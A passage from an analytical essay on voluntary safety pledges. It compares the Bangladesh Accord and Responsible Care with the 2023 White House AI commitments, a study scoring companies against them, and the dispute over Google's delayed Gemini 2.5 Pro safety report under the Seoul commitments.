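The two arbitrations began in 2016 at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. According to IndustriALL, one of the two global union federations that brought the cases, the unions argued that the brands had not required their suppliers to make repairs by the mandatory deadlines, and had not negotiated prices and terms that would let the suppliers afford them (*Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*). Covington (2018), the law firm acting for the unions, reported that the tribunal found the claims admissible in September 2017, which meant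 it could go on to decide them.

Both brands settled before the tribunal decided the cases. The first settled in December 2017 for an undisclosed sum. The second settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million, of which $2 million went toward repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work on supply chains, according to IndustriALL. The tribunal formally ended both cases on July 17, 2018, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) records.

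The unions called the second settlement one of the largest payments a brand had ever made to remedy dangers in its supply chain. But $2 million across 150 factories is roughly $13,000 each, about a tenth of the International Labour Organization's lower figure for a typical factory's repairs. The sum may still have been reasonable, because by 2018 the factories had finished much of the work and other brands shared responsibility for many of them. Because both brands settled, no arbitrator decided what the vague clause on financing required. The brands' names also stayed secret, so the companies that had resisted the Accord most avoided the publicity that H&M received because it was well known.

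The arbitrations probably mattered most as a threat. A brand that received a letter from the unions knew that arbitration could follow, and that it would then have to spend management time and money on lawyers, and perhaps on repairs. It could usually avoid this by putting more staff on the problem.

### Would it have worked anywhere?

Reinecke and Donaghey chose the Accord partly because it was a rare success, and much of their account relies on what participants told them. They also say it helped that the disaster was enormous, a limited number of buyers controlled the orders, and the country depended on garment exports. Almost any agreement might have done well under those conditions.

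The best evidence that the unions' position inside the Accord made a difference is the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which 28 mostly North American companies set up after the same disaster. It covered the same industry in the same country, but business ran it. When it expired in 2018, its members went back to auditing their suppliers individually. The comparison is imperfect, because companies that preferred the Alliance may have been less willing to commit from the start.

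The Accord, by contrast, kept growing. Its members extended it in 2018 and added a clause protecting workers' freedom to organize so they could report unsafe conditions. A Bangladeshi court's order to close the Accord's local operation gave brands a possible excuse to leave, but H&M warned that closing it too early might lead buyers to reconsider their orders from the country. By September 2023, 198 companies had signed the successor agreement, the International Accord, and by January 2024, 100 had joined a version for Pakistan.

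One of the Accord's staff recalled brands saying in 2013 that they had signed with a gun to their heads and would never sign such a thing again. Reinecke and Donaghey argue that the brands changed their minds because they had spent tens of millions of dollars and moved more of their orders to Bangladesh, so they stood to lose if the program collapsed. This resembles the creeping commitment that Haack and colleagues described among the Equator banks, but the evidence is stronger because it includes signatures, payments and repaired buildings as well as changes in what companies said.

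### Evidence, standing and the price of a breach

The Accord made it easier than Responsible Care did for outsiders to hold companies to their commitments. Under Responsible Care, chemical companies sent their progress reports to their trade association. The public could see their emissions only because of a separate federal law, and two academics had to use extensive statistical analysis to judge the code from those figures. The Accord's signatories agreed to publish evidence for each factory, so campaigners only had to add it up. But brands kept their financial help to suppliers confidential, which made the clause on that help, the vaguest in the agreement, also the hardest to check.

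The two pledges differed just as much in standing, the recognized right to bring a complaint. Under Responsible Care, people living beside a chemical plant could complain to the company or to a newspaper, but only a board of chemical executives could discipline a member. Under the Accord, unions representing the garment workers could bring a case. Factory owners had no such right. They had to make the repairs or lose their customers, yet they had no seat at the negotiations, and their resentment helped lead to the court case that nearly ended the program.

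A chemical company that broke its Responsible Care commitments risked little. Under the Accord, factories faced the heaviest penalty, since they could lose orders from more than 200 brands at once. A brand in breach risked bad publicity and a settlement, but $2.3 million is a small sum for a large retailer. It may have mattered more that someone other than the brands could demand the money.

### Pledges that make laws seem unnecessary

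Companies also make safety pledges to avoid regulation. King and Lenox note that the Chemical Manufacturers Association was founded to protect its members from harmful government rules and remained strongly committed to preventing outside intervention. A pledge can help prevent regulation even if it changes nothing in the plants, as long as the people who would otherwise demand a law believe the problem is under control.

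*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Relatively modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The effect on activists and officials is more striking, because they might be expected to recognize the programs as a way to avoid regulation.

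Malhotra's explanation, in Stanford GSB (2019), is that companies signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are already dealing with the problem, to make costly regulation look unnecessary. The result also fits Tingley and Tomz's finding that a small climate pledge lowered support for larger cuts. But Malhotra and colleagues measured what people wanted and did not follow any bill through a legislature.

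Preempting a law is not always bad for the public. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) mathematically models the contest between companies, activists who can start a boycott, and a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves the administrative cost of writing and enforcing rules but also causes delay. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists. When a regulator is active, they do so to keep it from acting. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that any benefit depends on the companies' program being genuine.

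Responsible Care had some of the features that worry critics. The best available evidence suggests that it did not reduce its members' pollution, and it covered every member of the main trade association, which resembles the industry-wide participation that most weakened demand for law in the experiments. Even so, critics used the British version's tenth anniversary to call for stronger regulation in place of self-regulation, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000).

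In Bangladesh the laws already existed, but the government barely enforced them, and the Accord used the brands' buying power to do so instead. Critics said this bypassed the country's own institutions, and the Accord's defenders answered that those institutions were not ready. In early 2019, when factories under the Accord had completed 89 percent of their repairs, a government database showed that 346 of 400 factories under public inspection had completed less than 20 percent. The campaign groups that published this comparison were part of the Accord, but the European Commission had also found in 2018 that the government's inspection department was not yet fully working. The 2018 agreement was supposed to last until public regulators could take over, but its functions in Bangladesh passed instead to a new private council, on which the brands and unions share power with the factory owners.

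## The White House commitments of 2023 and the researchers who scored them

On July 21, 2023, President Biden announced that seven AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. The AI companies made their promises to the US government, whereas the clothing brands in Bangladesh had signed a contract with unions and the chemical companies answered to their trade association. The government had no AI law to enforce and set up no body to check on the AI companies. Researchers, journalists and campaigners did some of the checking instead.

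### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the three-page text from the September round, the companies promised to:

1. carry out red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its dangers, such as help with biological weapons or an ability to copy itself;
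2. share information about risks with one another and with governments, and set up or join a forum for the purpose;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which let anyone who steals them run it;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can recognize AI-generated sound and images;
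6. publish reports on significant new models, covering their abilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models to exceed. A company whose models trailed GPT-4 could therefore have kept releasing them without these promises ever applying. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, which brought in companies further behind. Neither version covered models that the companies had already released or later models weaker than the company's best.

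The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House did not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide when that condition was met, so a company could argue that a European or state law had already released it.

Five days after the announcement, Morar and Trivedi (2023) pointed out in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* that the companies had accepted no deadlines, audits or monitoring. The companies would consult civil society groups only on safety standards, and only when the companies thought it appropriate. Morar and Trivedi wanted the companies to agree on independent audits and on consequences for falling short.

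Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies also did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or how they would decide whether to let the public download a model's weights. A company could apparently find a serious danger, describe it in a report and release the model anyway without breaking a promise.

The companies may also have given up little by signing. The newsletter article *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested that they were possibly following most of the guidelines already. Within five days of the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices and the kind of forum the second commitment required. The speed suggests that they had already been planning it.

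### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Anyone who wanted to use the commitments as a yardstick first had to decide what would count as keeping them. The most thorough attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and two colleagues. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the text, and asked every question about each of the 16 companies, making 480 judgments in all.

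The seventh commitment shows how much work this took. Under its heading about research on societal risks, the companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and working to manage AI's risks. Wang and colleagues turned the first four phrases into four questions:

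- Does the company empower its trust and safety teams?
- Does it advance AI safety research?
- Does it take steps to advance privacy?
- Does it take steps to protect children?

They dropped the fifth phrase, about managing risks. Nor did they write a separate question about research on bias, although the heading mentions it.

Even these questions were too vague to answer, so the researchers wrote a further test for each. Only Google and Inflection passed the test for empowering trust and safety teams, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and to show in its documents that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

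The commitment to "protect children" was even harder to score. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct undermined the commitment. Meta received the point for working with two child protection organizations, though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers came to doubt whether such general commitments are meaningful.

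The third commitment was much easier to convert into questions because the White House text already described three practices for protecting model weights. There was one question each on keeping the weights in a secure environment, limiting access to staff who need it, and running a program to detect insider threats.

Wang and colleagues used evidence the companies had published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. Where a question concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship model.

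Two of the researchers independently used written criteria to answer all 480 questions about whether companies had shown that they were keeping their promises, giving a source and a quotation for each answer. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and all four authors then discussed the other 117 until they settled on a score. Wang and colleagues call the 75.6 percent substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time.

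### The results

The scores below are the percentages of the 30 questions that each company passed.

| Company | Signed | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80 |
| Google | July 2023 | 77 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73 |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43 |
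| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13 |

The abstract of the published conference version gives the average as 54 percent, the paper's results section gives 53.3 percent, and the first preprint by Wang and colleagues gives 52. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between OpenAI's and Apple's scores.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, and none passed all three questions. Only Anthropic said it had a program against insider threats. The paper's results section gives an average of 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and the other five each missed at least one question.

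Companies averaged 34 percent on the third-party reporting commitment, which concerns bounties. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly. No company received credit for helping citizens understand AI.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Forum membership itself explains a small part of that second gap, because seven companies received credit for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks, largely because they belonged to this one. The members were also mostly large companies that built the leading models, and such companies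 publish more about their work. The gap therefore doesn't show that joining the forum makes companies keep their promises.

### What a zero means

Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero because it had not said so publicly. It might have had good reason for this, since a detailed account of its defenses could help a thief. The eleven zeros therefore show a lack of public evidence and do not prove that eleven companies broke their commitments. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company passed each of the three questions, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

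The sixth commitment differs because the companies promised to publish reports. A missing report therefore comes much closer to a breach, provided the model was powerful enough for the commitment to apply. OpenAI, the top scorer, received no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses. In the first commitment, the companies also agreed to disclose their red-teaming procedures in these reports.

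The scoring also treated companies inconsistently when a commitment did not fit their business. Watermarking had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because companies that made no audio or images passed automatically. Anthropic received full marks, although it stated that its model Claude could produce only text (Anthropic, 2024). But companies that largely did not develop models could score zero for failing to show how they protected model weights. The automatic passes made the most difference near the bottom of the table. Palantir and Scale AI each passed 11 questions, four of them on watermarking. Without those four questions, both companies' scores would fall from 37 to 27 percent.

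A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how well a company did something. OpenAI passed all three questions on red-teaming, although the Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that the company rushed through internal testing of its GPT-4o model in one week. The Post quoted a whistleblower who said that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports, so the article could not affect the score.

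The scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The AI search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The study also had no earlier scores and no comparison group like the one King and Lenox had for Responsible Care. A comparable study would need to score the same companies as of early 2023, along with companies that never signed, such as Mistral AI. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making future commitments report after six months on what they have done, partly to reveal whether they changed their conduct.

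### Journalists ask the companies

Others had already checked the commitments without scoring them. For the first anniversary in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, her article found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* quotes Merve Hickok, an AI policy expert, on the anniversary. She saw good practices in the companies' own products but thought they fell far short on governance and the protection of rights.

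*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, drew on Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked AI companies' safety work. He pointed out that OpenAI's bounty program excluded problems with its models, although the companies had promised to reward people for finding weaknesses in their AI systems. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger the White House text names. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be considered a step toward self-copying.

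These findings partly match the later scores. Wang and colleagues also decided that Microsoft and Meta had not tested for all the listed dangers, and gave that point only to OpenAI and Anthropic. But they gave OpenAI both points for its bounties. The company may have widened its program in the second half of 2024, or the researchers may have read the commitment more generously than Stein-Perlman did. He admitted that the wording was loose enough that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies".

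Government officials were more easily satisfied. In September 2024 Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, said that the companies had kept their promise to publish a model card with every major new system. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reported his remark alongside updates from the companies. Buchanan considered only whether a card existed, whereas Wang and colleagues checked the contents and found gaps even at OpenAI. Six months after his remark, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card.

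Miller noticed that none of the companies used the word "audit" in their updates. They described red-teaming, workshops, competitions and memberships, all of which fitted the commitments. Outside audits like those Miller says the EU's AI Act requires would have gone further.

In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to signatories of the White House commitments and of a separate agreement on AI in elections. It reminded them of what they had signed and asked them to address each numbered commitment, so that outsiders could compare their answers. The replies that the Brennan Center (2025) published show how differently companies treated the request.

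Google answered the White House commitments one by one. Under the first, on red-teaming, it first listed a $10 million fund for outside safety research, then described its own testing. Under the second, on sharing information about risks, it listed its signature of the Seoul commitments, offering one voluntary promise as evidence that it had kept another. Amazon missed the deadline by 12 days and sent a general statement that opened with its "eight dimensions" of responsible AI and the security features of its products. It mentioned red-teaming, watermarks and the Frontier Model Forum, but left the Brennan Center to match them to the commitments.

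*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (Brennan Center, 2025) assessed only the election agreement, using signatories' replies to a request from the center. Only 12 of the 27 signatories replied. The paper rated companies on a three-step scale, accepted their accounts without checking them, and marked a commitment as not applicable where it was irrelevant to a company's products. That last rule is fairer than giving an automatic pass or a zero. But because the ratings relied on self-reports, a company could improve its rating by writing a better reply.

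Critics also used the commitments to argue for legislation. Testifying to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024, Harris (2024), who had worked on responsible AI at Meta, called them positive steps but not enough, and cited them as evidence that self-regulation would not work. He said that Facebook had voluntarily reduced the number of viral videos on its platform in 2018, that TikTok had taken the audience, and that Meta was now promoting the same kind of video to win it back. By this reasoning, a company that keeps a promise to limit its own business loses customers to competitors that never made one, however precisely the promise is worded. Harris did not accuse any company of breaking a particular commitment.

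### EPIC chooses other yardsticks

On October 29, 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate OpenAI. The FTC enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary*, a legal commentary, had argued that the agency could act on companies' public promises about AI. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) does not cite the White House commitments.

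Unfamiliarity does not explain this. Grant Fergusson, one of the three lawyers who signed the complaint, had told Transformer that summer that the companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much follow-through.

The omission makes sense in view of the law. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that brings no greater benefit. In deciding this, the FTC may take "established public policies" into account. EPIC therefore needed standards that governments had adopted, and it named four:

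- the AI principles of the OECD, which the United States had endorsed in 2019;
- the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights;
- the 2023 risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023.

None of these was a promise by OpenAI. EPIC used them to judge the company's collection of personal data from the web, its products' errors and biases, and its failure to show adequate testing.

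EPIC based its other main charge, deception, on OpenAI's own factual statements about privacy. OpenAI's website stated that ChatGPT "does not copy or store training information". EPIC cited an experiment in which researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities got ChatGPT to reveal large amounts of its training data. Whether the result refutes OpenAI's statement depends partly on what it means for a model to store something, but an investigator can at least test the statement. No similar experiment could show whether OpenAI was "advancing privacy", the phrase used in the seventh commitment.

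EPIC examined OpenAI's safety promises, citing a May 2024 update on the company's safety practices. Wang and colleagues count that update among the documents in which companies discuss their conduct in relation to the commitments. EPIC objected that the practices concentrated on remote catastrophes and neglected the inaccuracy and bias that consumers already faced, so a company could keep a promise to test for biological weapons and still fail by EPIC's standard.

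The press blurred this distinction. Miller described EPIC as saying that OpenAI had not lived up to its reporting commitments under the executive order, but the complaint argued that OpenAI had failed to show its products met the order's standards. Still, some of the remedies EPIC requested resemble the White House commitments, but with legal force. It asked the FTC to order OpenAI to test and monitor its models, submit to independent audits, and provide documents such as model cards and incident reports.

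### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed one of EPIC's four yardsticks less than three months after the complaint. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments survived because they were the companies' promises, not an act of the president. But the Biden administration, which had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, had left office.

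Anthropic later deleted the 2023 commitments from the part of its site that described its voluntary pledges, apparently without announcing it, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. A watchdog group called The Midas Project noticed the change. A newer set of White House commitments, on sexual abuse images, remained on the site. After the deletion became public, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honor its commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

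After Clark's answer, Anthropic could not easily claim later to have withdrawn from the commitments. In August 2025 it was still publishing an account of how it was meeting "our voluntary commitments" (Anthropic, 2025). Outsiders had therefore obtained a public reaffirmation, but the company had passed 80 percent of Wang and colleagues' questions and probably had little to fear from reaffirming the commitments.

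Wang and colleagues had praised the same Anthropic page as a model for other companies because it listed the company's pledges and matched them to its actions. An archived copy dated November 19, 2024 lists eight sets of commitments, including the 2023 White House commitments. Notes beneath each practice name related pledges, such as the Seoul commitments or a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, but never the 2023 White House commitments. When pledges overlap this much, a company can drop one without changing anything it does, and a reader cannot tell which practices depended on it.

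In 2023 the White House secured promises from companies about testing and reporting, but let them decide whether to release a model. By 2026 the federal government no longer left it to companies to decide who could use the most powerful models. In April Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to its model Mythos, whose hacking abilities had raised concerns about who should be able to use it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration reversing its policy on access. Anthropic then said in July that it was working with the government to admit more users, including partners abroad.

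## The Seoul commitments and Google's missing safety report

On May 21, 2024, ten months after the White House announcement, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit they were co-hosting in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were Elon Musk's xAI, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

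Some press reports, including those in TIME and Fortune, date the summit to February 2024, but the UK government's page shows that it first published the commitments on May 21. The companies' first deadline was in February 2025, which may explain the mistake.

### What the companies signed

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the commitments. The text opens with a list of practices, from red-teaming to watermarks, that largely repeats the White House commitments. One is a promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".

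The main new duty was to publish a safety framework, a document in which a company explains which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies had to publish these frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs describe what the companies promised to do, and four of them matter most for the disputes that followed:

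- Paragraph I: companies will assess the risks of their models, "including before deploying that model or system". They "should" also consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".
- Paragraph IV: companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set.
- Paragraph VII: companies will provide "public transparency" about how they are carrying out the earlier paragraphs, unless publication would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" and the harm would outweigh the benefit to society.
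- Paragraph VIII: companies will explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether they follow them. The text gives governments, academics, civil society and the public as examples of such outsiders.

Under the White House commitments, a company could find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway. Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments rules that out, at least on paper. But each company sets its own risk thresholds, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. A company can also change its approach, provided it publishes an update with its reasons.

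Paragraph VII lets the companies judge when an exception applies. They should still share what they hold back with "trusted actors" such as their home government, defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For Google that is the United States, so the British government has no special claim to Google's unpublished test results. Because paragraph VIII includes the words "if at all", a company can comply with it without letting any outsider test its models, as long as it discloses this.

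The commitments cover only frontier models, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced ones.

The Seoul commitments gave no one the power to enforce them. When a reporter asked the British government whether voluntary promises were enough, a spokesperson said the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). There was already some reason for doubt. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given access to the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), the government body that tests advanced models.

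### The first deadline

The promise to publish a framework was the easiest to check because it had a deadline and a visible result. The UK government had announced that the frameworks would come out before the French summit of early 2025. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later noticed Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments, built a Seoul Commitment Tracker to compare what each company published with what it had promised. In a February 2025 press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group announced that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise.

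Some signatories had published no framework. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, kept a list of published frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in March 2025 included ten of the original 16 signatories. One of the ten, xAI, had published only a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were absent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is recent enough to include Google's framework of September 2025, lists twelve frameworks, but the two additions came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the 16. By this count, the same six companies were still in breach more than half a year after the deadline.

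Google had published its framework in May 2024, well before the deadline. The dispute that brought the Seoul commitments into the news was about Google's handling of a particular model.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model. It said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks but published nothing about safety tests. Within days it opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and noted that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement.

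Google said it had not yet published a report because the model was still labelled experimental. On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model left that stage.

On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) brought the charge to a wider audience in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, an article for Fortune. They compared the release with the White House commitments, the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul text. A spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told them that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.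 Nolan and Kahn wrote that not answering might itself break the promise to explain what part governments play.

Google published a model card on April 16, 22 days after the release. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, and the card did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, called it "meager". He told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or might have a new policy of withholding results until a model reached all its users. According to Dataconomy, another critic, Thomas Woodside, noted that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February.

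On April 28 Google added a 17-page document with details of specific tests. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but had not reached a dangerous level. It mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, and a longer technical report in June did not name them either.

### The letter

On August 29, 2025, PauseAI UK, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Its volunteers had emailed members of parliament asking them to sign. Sixty parliamentarians had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, and the group's website later listed 63. The signatories came from both houses at Westminster and from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

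PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments. It demands that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models, and name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google's spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", and that its models went through rigorous checks by the UK institute and others, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". But Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. The spokesperson named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other outside testers. TIME's article does not state when they received the model.

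The carefully worded reply described the institute's checks as part of Google's "development process", so a reader who did not know the dates would probably assume the checks came before the release.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken promises too, and that the group had picked Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. Campaigners in Bangladesh had also singled out H&M for reasons other than having the worst record. Miller expected little from the promises and wanted "real regulation" instead. Peter Kyle, the technology minister at the time of the letter, had promised before the 2024 election to "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the press was reporting that the government had delayed its plans for AI regulation.

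### Which charges the text supports

The charge under paragraph VIII is the best supported. Google had promised to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in assessing its models, but from March until late August it did not do so for Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when journalists asked. The phrase "third-party external testers" shows that outsiders took part but gives almost no detail about how. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the letter, calls the failure to explain this an explicit violation.

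Google could argue that paragraph VIII concerns a company's general process rather than every model it releases, and that the paragraph never required anyone to name testers. This is a possible reading, but Google had published no general account from which a reader could have learned whether the British institute had tested this model. The exceptions for risk and commercial secrets appear in paragraph VII, not paragraph VIII, and Google did not rely on them in any of its public replies.

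Paragraph VII gives weaker support to the complaint about timing because it requires transparency without setting a date. The promise to "publicly report" a model's abilities and limitations sets no date either. A company that publishes 22 days late, or 34 days late with the details, has arguably still published. In its background document, PauseAI treats lateness as a violation of the "spirit" of paragraph I and does not list it as a separate breach of paragraph VII.

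Paragraph I requires companies to assess risks before deployment. Google maintained that it had done this internally, and no one has shown otherwise. The British institute's lack of access doesn't prove a breach either, because the wording is only that companies "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the institute is not part of Google's home government. If Apollo Research or another outside tester had the model before March 25, Google would have met even a demanding reading of the paragraph. If none did, Google would have ignored the most natural reading of the sentence on outside evaluations, but it could still argue that outside testing had not been appropriate.

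The signatories were right about the "experimental" label. The Seoul text defines the models it covers by their abilities and has no exemption for trial releases, and Google was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model. But the text does not define "deploying", so Google could argue that an experimental release did not count.

The letter's three demands would close these gaps by defining deployment, adding a timetable and requiring names and dates for every release. They are therefore better understood as proposed amendments than as promises Google had already made, although PauseAI UK presented them as a way of honoring the existing promises.

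### Late report or missing tests?

Some people who follow AI safety closely thought the campaigners had picked the wrong target. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher who had earlier criticized OpenAI's bounty program, wrote that he did not feel good about the letter. He argued that Google had promised to report capabilities but had not promised to do so on release day. He also thought that most of the danger comes from companies using powerful models internally, so the day of public release is a poor moment to insist on disclosure. He ranked Google third or better among AI companies at publishing test results, with Meta and xAI far behind.

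Others disputed all three points. One argued that a promise to inform the public obviously implies that the information will arrive in time to be useful, and that Google could have written a two-month delay into the promise if it had wanted one. Another replied to the point about internal use that Google's promise concerned public releases, so that was where outsiders had leverage. On the ranking, the response was that Meta and xAI already had poor reputations for safety, while few people knew that Google, which had a better one, had fallen short.

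The disagreement narrowed once the participants separated the report from the tests. Stein-Perlman's critics mainly objected that Google had not tested the model thoroughly before releasing it. They saw the report's month-long delay as a sign of this, and TIME's finding about the British institute as confirmation. One participant preferred a deadline of a month after release, because a release-day deadline would lead companies to rush their tests and force safety staff to neglect more important work. Stein-Perlman, who had first written without reading the background document, agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied, but said that maybe he just didn't care much about these commitments.

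The evidence doesn't fully support the critics' inference. A company can finish its tests and still publish late, as Bankston had suggested. OpenAI made a similar claim about its Deep Research tool, whose safety report also came 22 days after release. But outsiders could infer little else, and Google, which had the test records, could have settled the matter by publishing the test dates.

The argument also shows how accountability politics can pull campaigners away from what they care about most. If the worst risks come from models that companies use internally, a campaign built on public-release promises will focus on the lesser problem because that is the one companies have made promises about. The letter's defenders accepted this but argued that if Google could ignore even this promise, no later promise would mean much.

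### xAI's limit on lying

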